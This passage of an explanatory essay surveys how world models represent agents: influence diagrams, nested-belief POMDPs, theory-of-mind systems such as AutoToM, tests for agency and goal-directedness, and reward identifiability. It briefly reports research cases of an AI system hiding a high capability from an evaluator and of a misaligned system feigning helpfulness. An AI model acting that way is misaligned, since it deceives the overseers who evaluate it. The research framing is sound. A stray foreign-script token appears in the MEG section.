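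Researchers disagree about how far such methods had come by 2015. Russell considered general-purpose inference still too slow and wrote that little was known about how to make learning new dependencies and predicates feasible. A reply in Communications of the ACM disputed both points and said he had overlooked statistical relational learning, a field devoted to learning models of this kind. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) keeps the problem small by adding only a few generic objects to the named ones. The number added equals the maximum nesting depth of "for every" and "there is" in any of the model's rules.

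### Agents who think about other agents

The porter steals when he believes the owner is away, and the owner might pretend to leave in order to catch him. A model of either one has to contain a model of the other. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a causal graph for such situations. It has chance nodes for events, decision nodes for choices, and utility nodes for how much each agent gains or loses. Each decision or utility node belongs to one agent, and the arrows into a decision show what that agent knows when making it. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a plain causal graph does not distinguish between these kinds of node.

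A plain graph and a MAID can give different predictions for the same agents. Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, give an example with two baseball managers. Alice can tell a runner to steal a base, and Bob can order a pitch that makes the runner easier to catch. In a plain graph, the modeller writes down how often each manager does this, for example that Alice orders a steal 75% of the time when her team is ahead. In the MAID, each manager picks the best response to the other, and the solution has Alice ordering a steal only 20% of the time when ahead. If Bob's options changed, the MAID could be solved again to get a new prediction for Alice, while the plain graph would still predict 75%.

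A single MAID assumes that everyone knows what game they are playing. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, consider an AI system that is wrong about the game. A human who can already see the system's capabilities is testing whether it reports them honestly. The system thinks the test is for dangerous capabilities and that the human can see only its report. It therefore hides a high capability, and the human refuses to deploy it because it lied. To represent this, Foxabbott and colleagues give each agent its own diagram of the game, along with beliefs about which diagrams the others have. This example needs only two diagrams, even though the beliefs about beliefs never end. The human is certain of the true diagram, while the system is certain of the mistaken one and assumes that the human is too.

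Real agents and practical models both limit how deeply they nest beliefs about other agents' beliefs. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard description of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of the world. In an interactive POMDP, the agent is uncertain about both the physical world and other agents' models of it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) builds these models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about the others' level-0 models, and so on.

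If an agent considers M possible models of the other at each level, solving level l means solving on the order of M^l separate POMDPs. With ten models, the count grows as follows:

Level 1: 10

Level 2: 100

Level 3: 1,000

Level 4: 10,000

This is for two agents, but if twenty employees each model the other nineteen, there are 380 views of one person by another, 7,220 views of someone's view, and 137,180 at the next level, before counting the alternative models within each view. Computation also grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans, according to *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012). *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) simplifies the problem by letting every agent see the whole state, but solving one level still requires solving those below it. From the second level of nesting onwards, beliefs also have no general finite form, according to *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods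 for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), so a modeller has to limit their complexity.

Foxabbott and colleagues stop the hierarchy at a finite depth. At the lowest level, they give every other agent a fixed policy and treat it as "a non-agent part of the environment". So the porter's model of the owner may be only a timetable of what the owner does, even in a theory that gives the owner a full agent variable elsewhere.

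### AutoToM

Modellers usually choose by hand which mental states to include in a model. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates that choice. It answers questions about the people in a story or video, using a language model at every stage.

It begins by extracting the characters' names, the person the question is about, and the order of events. It then proposes the smallest set of mental variables that might answer the question, looking only at the latest moment. For each hidden variable, the language model suggests a few possible values and estimates the probabilities that link them, such as how likely an action is under a given belief and goal. AutoToM discards the implausible values and combines the rest by inverse planning. It scores the result as follows:

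score = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × number of mental variables

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. If the score is below −0.693, AutoToM tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about another person's belief, and keeps whichever addition raises the score most. When no addition helps, it adds the previous moment to the model and starts again. Each moment has 30 possible arrangements of variables, so two moments give 900 possible models and three give 27,000.

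One test story is about Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey sneaks in and nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The first model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. It gives a 50% probability that she believes the roses are fresh, and scores −0.733. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Since she would be unlikely to use damaged roses, the probability rises to 97% and the score to −0.195.

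The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five benchmarks. AutoToM uses GPT-4o as its language model. For the last column, the researchers chose the mental variables themselves.

| Benchmark | Content | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | Variables chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Stories about moved objects | 77.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| BigToM | Everyday stories about one person | 82.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
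| MMToM-QA | A person searching a flat | 44.0 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
| MuMA-ToM | People helping or hindering each other | 63.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about others' beliefs | 50.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Average | | 63.4 | 80.9 | 82.7 |

Automatic selection lowers accuracy by less than two points on average. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results show how much the method helped a model far weaker than today's. The largest gain was more than 31 points, on MMToM-QA. On the Hi-ToM questions with four levels of nesting, GPT-4o answered 25% correctly and AutoToM 55%, although AutoToM scored 95% on questions about where objects really were. Each question took about 30 calls to the language model. Including every moment of the story from the start nearly doubled the amount of text processed and lowered average accuracy to 78.0%, apparently because irrelevant events led to errors.

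AutoToM's score is a flawed guide to which mental states exist because it measures how sure a model is of its answer, whereas a posterior depends on how well a theory predicts the data. A confident model therefore scores equally well whether its answer is right or wrong. The threshold is also low. With three mental variables and two possible answers, a probability of about 67% is enough to stop.

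AutoToM also creates variables only for characters whom the text names. The monkey in Kavya's story is an agent too, and it causes all the trouble, but the model represents it only as a change in the state of the roses. The pharmacy's model treats the porter in roughly the same way.

### Later systems

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, keep the structure of the agent fixed and focus on estimating its actions well. They train a small language model on simulated households and use the resulting change in its predictions to steer a much larger model with up to 405 billion parameters. This scalable Bayesian planner reached 81.3% on MMToM-QA, 4.6 points above the best earlier method, while people scored 93.0%. The method assumes that there is one person, who is looking for something in a flat, and that the relevant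 beliefs are about where objects are.

*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents PIP-ToM, a successor to AutoToM that passed the human score on that benchmark. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character saw, heard and did, so an event can support a claim about Kavya's beliefs only if Kavya had access to it. It scored 95.0% on MMToM-QA and 92.6% on MuMA-ToM, again using GPT-4o. In a test built from 50 stories, the separate records raised accuracy about beliefs from 22% to 99% when an object moved without the character's knowledge. The system still needs a finished, ordered record of events, a list of candidate answers and an existing model of the mental variables.

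Liao and colleagues describe two other systems from 2026, MindZero and PDDL-Mind. MindZero learns to infer mental states in a single pass. Its training needs no labelled mental states, but does need a planner to estimate how likely each action is. PDDL-Mind translates a story into a formal planning language and checks each action against rules its designers wrote beforehand.

Translating a story into code is a step towards writing whole agent models as programs. A probabilistic program makes random choices, and each possible run represents a possible world. Russell points out that a run can create new objects, so a program could in principle add agents as it goes. Language models can already write and revise statistical models in this form. But the system from *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, which builds its own agent models, still starts from a situation someone has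 described in words, and the description will normally include the agents involved.

### Finding agents in raw video

*Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference* (Muppidi, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Harvard, describes a program meant to find agents in the pixels of simple video games without any labels. The program divides each frame into "slots", each of which should come to represent one thing in the scene. For each slot, it infers a hidden action that would explain the change from one frame to the next, and uses that action to predict the next frame. A wall's changes can be predicted without an action, but a player's can't, because the player could go left or right.

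The thesis reports that its program predicted actions and goals better than the baselines in three games, by up to 33% when the agents or layouts were new. The program also correctly predicted that an agent would take the direct route to its goal once an obstacle was gone, as infants expect in similar experiments.

The designer fixes the number of slots and possible actions in advance, so the program cannot add a slot for another agent. The program also assigns an action to every slot, including the walls, and does not identify which slots are agents. In Muppidi's version, the prior over actions is a set of learned frequencies that doesn't depend on the situation. That prior would not distinguish a thief who steals when the owner is away from a freezer that fails equally often at random.

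### Evidence from outside staged scenes

The AutoToM benchmarks consist of short written stories and simulated households, many generated by a program. The strongest evidence from real data comes from open-universe models of things that have no goals. NET-VISA, a system for monitoring the nuclear test-ban treaty, infers which earthquakes and explosions occurred from detections, 90% of which are false alarms. Russell reports that in 2009 it missed 11.1% of events between magnitudes 3 and 4, while the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4%. Another open-universe model inferred which academic papers exist from citations full of errors, and made a third to a half as many errors as the CiteSeer database.

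Governments decide whether to conduct nuclear tests, but NET-VISA has no variable for a government. Under the treaty's rules, it assumes that man-made events are equally likely anywhere on Earth. It can therefore locate an explosion without representing who wanted it, which suits an impartial monitor but would not help anyone predict the next test.

In an older study, Gal and Pfeffer built a model that represented what each player believed about the other. It beat the top programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition without being given their strategies beforehand. This shows that nested models can handle unfamiliar agents, though the game had only three moves and the opponent's presence was known in advance.

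### A firm, a market and a crowd

None of these benchmarks includes questions about a firm, a market or a crowd, so there is little direct evidence on how many variables each should get, but the formal models suggest some answers.

A model can use one variable for the wholesaler that supplies the pharmacy, with a goal such as selling off old stock. This description is short and keeps working when employees leave. But in a MAID as Gal and Pfeffer define it, an agent still knows at each decision whatever it knew at earlier ones, and this isn't true of every firm. If the sales team promises a delivery and the warehouse never hears about it, the two decisions can't belong to the same agent, and the model will predict deliveries better with a variable for each department. A saleswoman whose bonus depends on this month's orders may need her own variable.

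The wholesale price of paracetamol depends on thousands of buyers and sellers, and an equation for supply and demand probably predicts it better than treating the market as an agent with a goal. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow for models like this equation, which they call subintentional. The simplest kind assumes that others act according to a fixed but unknown set of probabilities. This works for the pharmacy's owner because the market doesn't react to a single small shop. If one large buyer starts to hoard paracetamol and watch what competitors do, the model needs an agent variable for that buyer, but the equation can still cover the rest of the market.

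The pharmacy's customers on a busy Saturday hardly need separate names. If there are 200 of them and each is either stocking up or not, there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to assign those goals. But if the customers are interchangeable, the pharmacy only needs to know how many are stocking up, which leaves 201 possibilities. An open-universe model can describe them all with one number statement and one rule. During a shortage, their choices are no longer independent, because people buy more when they expect others to buy. The model then needs a variable for that expectation, and one variable for the whole crowd may predict the queue better than 200 separate goals.

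## What makes a component of a model an agent?

A modeller can decide case by case whether to model the porter, the wholesaler or the paracetamol market as having a goal, by checking which choice predicts best. But a rule that every agent gets a labelled variable requires a general test that can classify any component as an agent or not, including the stockroom thermostat and the program that reorders stock. Researchers have proposed two such formal tests, which give different results for some fairly ordinary machines.

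### The intentional stance

Both tests start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between several strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance means applying the laws of physics to the thing's parts. The design stance means assuming that it will work as its designer intended. The intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent that will do whatever it believes will satisfy its desires. The pharmacy's owner takes the intentional stance towards the clerk and the physical stance towards a bottle falling off a shelf. On Dennett's view, people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do.

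Almost any system's behaviour fits some goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the example of a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20°, and so behaves as if 20° were its goal. A rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that every system has at least one description in terms of goals and beliefs, though possibly a trivial one. A test for agency therefore has to do more than find a goal that fits. It can compare the description that uses the goal with one that doesn't, or it can change the system's circumstances and check whether its behaviour adapts.

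### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, chose the comparison. They define a device as a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent is a goal combined with a planner that works out which outputs serve it. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, and calculates how probable the outputs are under each kind of description. Bayes' rule then gives

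P(agent | inputs and outputs) = A ÷ (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the outputs over all candidate agents, weighted by each agent's prior, and D is the same average over all candidate devices. The formula is this short because the observer starts by giving the two classes equal probability.

When the devices are computer programs, each can have a prior of 2^(−description length), like the theories in Scientist AI. A program can include a planner, which limits how much worse a device can score than an agent. The earlier comparison between a thieving porter and the rule that stock runs short when the owner is away was an informal version of this one.

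Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing red, green, blue and magenta balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations. A deterministic device has one fixed move for each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible deterministic devices. The method also allows devices to make errors. An agent has one of only four possible goals, one for each balloon. It makes one of the best moves towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over values of ε, so nobody has to guess in advance how reliable the agent is.

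The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths and computed −ln(probability of the path) under each description. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Devices | Agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning at every wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
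| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

A difference of one unit makes the better description e (about 2.7) times as probable as the other. The direct path to the magenta balloon therefore favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy path to the blue balloon favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the difficulty of reaching that balloon makes up for the wasted steps.

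The path with two destinations is classified as an agent only because the researchers allowed goals to change along the way. With a fixed goal, the agents' figure was 92.14, and the path would have been classified as a device. The list of goals matters as well. "Avoid walls" was not one of the four goals, so no candidate agent could have had it, even though the triangle's turning at walls could suggest that goal.

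The random path's 92% probability of coming from a device is less informative than it sounds, because the method has to divide all the probability between agents and devices, even when both predict badly. Here, guessing each move with probability one quarter would give 138.63, which is better than either description.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The pharmacy's clerk passes this test if, for example, an announced audit changes what the clerk writes in the book.

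Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

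An ordinary causal graph of this scene has an arrow from the mouse's decision to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each of these variables with a mechanism variable, which sets how the original variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for position is the 0.75, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the 0.9, and the mechanism for the decision is the mouse's rule for choosing.

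A mechanism intervention changes one of these settings in a way that the mouse can learn about, for instance over many trials. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the two chances swap and the mouse should switch to left. It should also switch to left if the cheese keeps its original odds but the ice makes the mouse slip three times in four, because choosing left is then the best way to end up on the right. The mouse's rule responds to both mechanisms, even though both concern things that happen after it decides. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, would not show this response, because the mouse could not adapt.

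The same kind of experiment can distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If someone arranges for the cheese to arrive regardless of where the mouse stands, the mouse no longer has a reason to care about the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese.

Three algorithms turn this idea into a procedure:

1. Mechanised causal graph discovery runs the experiments. It holds all the variables fixed except two, changes one of them, and draws an arrow if the other responds. It then repeats the experiments with downstream effects cut off, and marks as "terminal" the arrows that show an agent caring about something for its own sake.
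2. Agency identification finds the agents in the finished graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility (something an agent wants) if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.
3. Mechanism identification works in reverse. It starts from a diagram with labelled decisions and utilities, and works out which mechanisms each decision should respond to.

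Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct diagram of agents. They also prove that the second and third undo each other, with some restrictions on the starting graph, so the causal graph and the diagram of agents are two ways to describe one system. The proofs rest on five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
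- Every agent responds optimally to every mechanism intervention.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Optimal response is a strong assumption for a clerk who makes mistakes. Under weaker assumptions, the method still finds decisions, but it may also mark other things as decisions. The fourth assumption nearly stipulates which components are agents, since it rules out anything that responds like an agent without being one. Most real pharmacies could not meet the fifth. Researchers could run the experiments on a theory inside the world model, but they would learn only whether the theory represents the clerk as adapting.

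Kenton and colleagues discuss two failures of the first assumption. When a person and a robot share one utility, the second algorithm merges them into a single agent. In the other example, one agent can affect its payoff only through another agent's reaction to its policy, and the algorithm doesn't detect the first agent. The merging is a practical problem for labels, since two employees who cared only about the shop's profits would share one variable.

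### Five borderline cases

The table applies both tests to the same five things. Neither group of researchers worked through all five, so some verdicts extend their reasoning.

| Component | Better described as an agent or a device? | Would it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Device | No |
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Device, or too close to call | No |
| Thermostat | Too close to call | No, but yes with its designers |
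| Go-playing network without search | Agent | No, but yes with its training |
| Frozen policy from reinforcement learning | Agent, if a simple goal predicts it | Usually no, but yes with its training |

The stone is easy to classify as a non-agent. Newton's laws predict that it falls along a parabola, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. It would also fall in the same way whatever the consequences of landing.

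Kenton and colleagues use the rock to argue that the comparison with devices considers only what a system actually does, so an accidental success could count as a goal. The general point is right, but the rock is a weak example. "Stay still" is at least as short as "reduce the flow", and both predict the rock's behaviour perfectly, so the comparison shouldn't favour describing it as an agent. The rock better illustrates their other criticism, that a goal cannot shorten the description of a system with only a few possible behaviours.

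Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally long, and in a normal house they predict the same behaviour, so watching for longer doesn't help to decide between them. If these are the only two candidates, the probability that the thermostat is an agent stays at 20% if the rule is two bits shorter, and at 80% if the goal is two bits shorter. The verdict could therefore depend on the language used to write the descriptions.

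The causal test settles the matter with an experiment. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will switch it on when the room gets cold, and keep it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this test it isn't an agent. But this experiment would settle the comparison too, since the rule predicts the behaviour and the goal doesn't. The tests therefore disagree partly because they use different data. Orseau and colleagues use whatever the system happens to do, while Kenton and colleagues require observations of it in altered conditions.

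The intentional stance and the causal test conflict most sharply over the policy network in AlphaGo, the go program that DeepMind described in 2016. The network could play at a high level without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing its many apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues conclude that it strongly invites the intentional stance, even though it only reacts to the board. But it is not an agent by the causal test, because the frozen network would presumably keep playing for more territory if the rules changed so that the player with less won.

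Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Once training stops, the policy usually can't adapt to a change in what its actions do. But a language model may well play a game differently if its prompt explains that the rules have changed, even though its weights are fixed. Abel and colleagues point out that a fixed mapping from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the mapping itself has to change.

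### Why the training process changes the verdict

A thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. A training process would have produced a different Go network under different rules. Each of these systems passes the causal test if its designers or training process are counted as part of it, because the larger system adapts to the effects of its actions. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight as well as an inconvenience, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

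A world model's predictions can depend on whether it treats a program alone as the agent or the program together with the vendor that retrains it. Suppose a pharmacy's ordering program learned by reinforcement to keep costs down, and the wholesaler replaces its bulk discount with a surcharge on large orders. If nobody retrains the program, it will probably keep placing large orders, and an agent variable with the goal "low costs" will wrongly predict small ones. If the vendor retrains the program every week, the same variable will soon be right. Predicting tomorrow's order therefore requires modeling only the program as it is now, but predicting next year's orders also requires modeling the vendor.

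A component that is not an agent can also be unsafe. As long as conditions resemble those of its training, the frozen program can be very good at keeping costs low, and it could do a lot of damage that way, for example by never stocking an expensive medicine that few customers need.

Both tests need someone to choose where the system begins and ends, and the training process is only one of the choices. Kenton and colleagues describe a graph that includes a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. In this graph, the blueprint is a decision that somebody made to get correct readings. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm marks the thermometer as the decision. They also describe a reinforcement-learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions using rewards predicted by a "critic". A detailed graph of this system contains two agents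 with different aims and a coarser graph contains one, but both graphs are accurate.

There is no standard method for drawing the boundaries of an agent within a model. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes that an entity is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Both a soap bubble and a bacterium meet this condition, so it can identify possible agents but can't establish which of them are agents. Biehl doesn't define what it means to pursue a goal.

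### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the causal test's yes-or-no result with a number. They object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the test finds an agent only if they are included. Scientist AI's theories give every variable a mechanism but don't represent that mechanism as a separate variable, so somebody would have to add the mechanism variables before running the test.

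Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses the noisy-rational rule from inverse planning. For a suspected goal, it finds the value of β at which the rule best predicts the system's actions, and then compares that prediction with random guessing:

MEG = average of ln(probability of the chosen action under the best-fitting rule) − ln(1 ÷ number of available actions)

If there are several decisions, their scores add up. Suppose a mouse can tell which of two sides the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time.

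Best-fitting rule: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 on MEG, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from it gets the same score, because MEG measures how well the goal predicts behaviour, including behaviour that avoids the goal. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect the outcome. If the goal is unknown, an algorithm can search a class of possible goals for the one that gives the highest score.

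MEG depends heavily on what the researcher measures. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the candidate goals can include its own actions, because "do exactly what it does" then counts as a goal. A system pursuing something the researcher didn't measure may get a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a goal that predicts behaviour in familiar conditions may not predict it in new ones, where the causal test has the advantage.

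Other researchers have tried to separate goals from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means random performance. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest tower it could have built with accurate measurements, but it can still score 1 by fully using the abilities it has. The researcher has to know the task in advance, so the method can't reveal a goal that nobody suspected.

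*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as beliefs should, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) define goal-directedness as the probability of getting a given policy by choosing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting that policy by picking one at random. They then trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed systems.

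For language models, Xu and Rivera needed a stand-in for this ratio. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or part of one) and others on a single random token. A classifier could tell the two kinds of copies apart from their internal activations, even on a second set of problems. The two kinds of training therefore leave different traces, but finding this difference is still far from detecting a goal.

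Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such classifier can work in general. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many ways a network can implement the same goal. This result is compatible with Xu and Rivera's, because Xu and Rivera's classifiers used activations instead of raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. A good fit may be enough for a label in a world model, because the label is already part of a model.

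Behaviour may also become less informative as AI systems improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong goals may behave helpfully because helpfulness serves those goals. Such a system would still look goal-directed, so this problem affects which goal to write in the variable more than whether to include the variable.

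### Can a threshold support a yes-or-no label?

Some evaluators already turn degrees of agency into categories. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that assigns AI systems levels on dimensions such as purpose and coherence, and uses those levels as thresholds for managing risk. At level 0 for purpose, a system has no representation of a goal and only reacts. AlphaGo's policy network would be hard to place on that scale, because it only reacts but is very good at winning.

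The output of the comparison with devices is the easiest to convert into a label, because it is a probability, and the costs of the two possible errors then determine where to draw the line. Suppose that leaving an agent unlabelled does 100 times as much harm as labelling a device. The label is worth adding if

100 × P(agent) > 1 − P(agent)

which is true whenever P(agent) is above about 1%. At this threshold, the triangle that moved at random gets a label, since its probability of being an agent was 8%, and so does the thermostat. The triangle that ran in circles does not. The surplus labels do little harm to predictions, but a filter that refuses questions about agents would also refuse questions about the heating.

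A threshold on MEG is harder to defend because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. A perfectly predictable clerk can score at most 0.69 for one night's entry and 253 for a year's. Dividing by the maximum would correct for this, but the score also depends on how difficult the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The optimal policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four did, so a cut-off of 25 would label it an agent only in the first case. Theעל score is lower in the second case because more policies reach an easy goal by accident, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal.

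*A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) treats autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness as separate conditions, which a system can meet in different combinations, instead of setting a single cut-off. A world model could similarly record which tests a component has passed. The thermostat's entry would show that a goal describes it about as well as a rule does, and that it doesn't adapt when the heater's effect changes. The owner could then decide which fact matters for a particular question.

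Whatever the threshold, a high score supports the label much better than a low score supports leaving it off. A high score means that at least one goal predicts the system well, while a low score means only that no goal on the list did. The list may have been short, like the four balloons, or may have left out the variable the system actually pursues. An unlabelled component should therefore come with a note of the goals tested and the test conditions.

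## Is the goal written in the variable the agent's real goal?

An auditor who opens the clerk's agent variable might read "goal: accurate books". The world model inferred this entry from the clerk's behaviour, but quite different goals can produce the same behaviour. In some of these cases, collecting more of the same data doesn't help distinguish the goals.

Suppose that some clerks want accurate books but misread the shelves. They see full boxes at the front, never notice the gaps behind them, and believe every night that stock is fine. Under the noisy-rational choice rule with β at 3, such a clerk writes "not short" with probability 0.953 every night, and so does a clerk who wants to hide shortfalls. Let the prior probabilities be 93% for wanting accuracy and seeing the shelves properly, 5% for hiding, and 2% for wanting accuracy but misreading. After two short nights on which the clerk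 wrote "not short", the weights are:

Accuracy, sees properly: 0.93 × 0.047² = 0.002

Hiding: 0.05 × 0.953² = 0.045

Accuracy, misreads: 0.02 × 0.953² = 0.018

Dividing by the total gives 3%, 69% and 28%. Further bad nights push the 3% towards zero and leave hiding at 71% and misreading at 29%. The figures then stay at those prior odds of 5 to 2, because both explanations predict every entry equally well.

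### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function, a rule that gives points to outcomes, from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys it together with its counterpart in economics, and reports that researchers in both fields face the problem that several reward functions can explain the same choices. Some differences between these functions are harmless, such as a constant added to every reward, but others look like different goals.

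For example, suppose the clerk values a reward tomorrow night at 0.9 of the same reward tonight. Goal A gives one point for each accurate entry. Goal B does too, but it also gives 18 points for every "not short" entry and takes away 20 points the night after. On the night of the entry, that penalty is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, so it cancels the bonus. A clerk would make the same entries under either goal, although an auditor who read goal B would see a large bonus for "not short". *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no method can separate two such goals from behaviour alone, since the data have the same distribution under both.

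Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. For a noisily rational agent whose whole policy the observer knows, the two kinds are potential shaping and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. More changes leave a perfectly rational agent's behaviour the same, because its choices depend on which action is best but not on how much better it is.

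The ambiguity doesn't matter if all the compatible rewards lead to the same answer. Goals A and B, for example, give the same predictions for this clerk in this pharmacy. But Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward learned in one environment can be wrong in another, because it may give any value to actions whose effects are different there.

### When the observer is slightly wrong about the agent

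All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent chooses. Suppose the clerk has goal A and values tomorrow's rewards at 0.8 of tonight's, but the observer assumes 0.9. Under that assumption, accurate entries fit both goals, so the observer may write goal B in the variable. But at 0.8, the 20-point penalty is worth only 16 points against a bonus of 18. The two-point difference outweighs the one point for accuracy, so a clerk with goal B would hide every shortfall. A smaller mistake can have the same effect if the bonus and penalty are larger. If the true figure is 0.899, a bonus of 1,800 and a penalty of 2,000 also leave a two-point difference.

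*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a small error in an observer's assumptions can lead it to infer a reward far from the agent's true one. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the observer's discount rate is wrong by any amount, or the observer is wrong about what actions do, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

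One of their examples is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward gives 1 point for any of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for going straight right and gives 2 points for each diagonal, which also averages 1 point. If the rest of the grid follows the same pattern, the two rewards produce the same behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always goes straight, the first reward favours moving right and the second favours moving left.

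A wrong value of β causes no error on this scale, because it only makes all the rewards larger or smaller. This result assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete policy. In the earlier calculation, β greatly changed the probability that the clerk was hiding something, but the observer there had only two nights of data.

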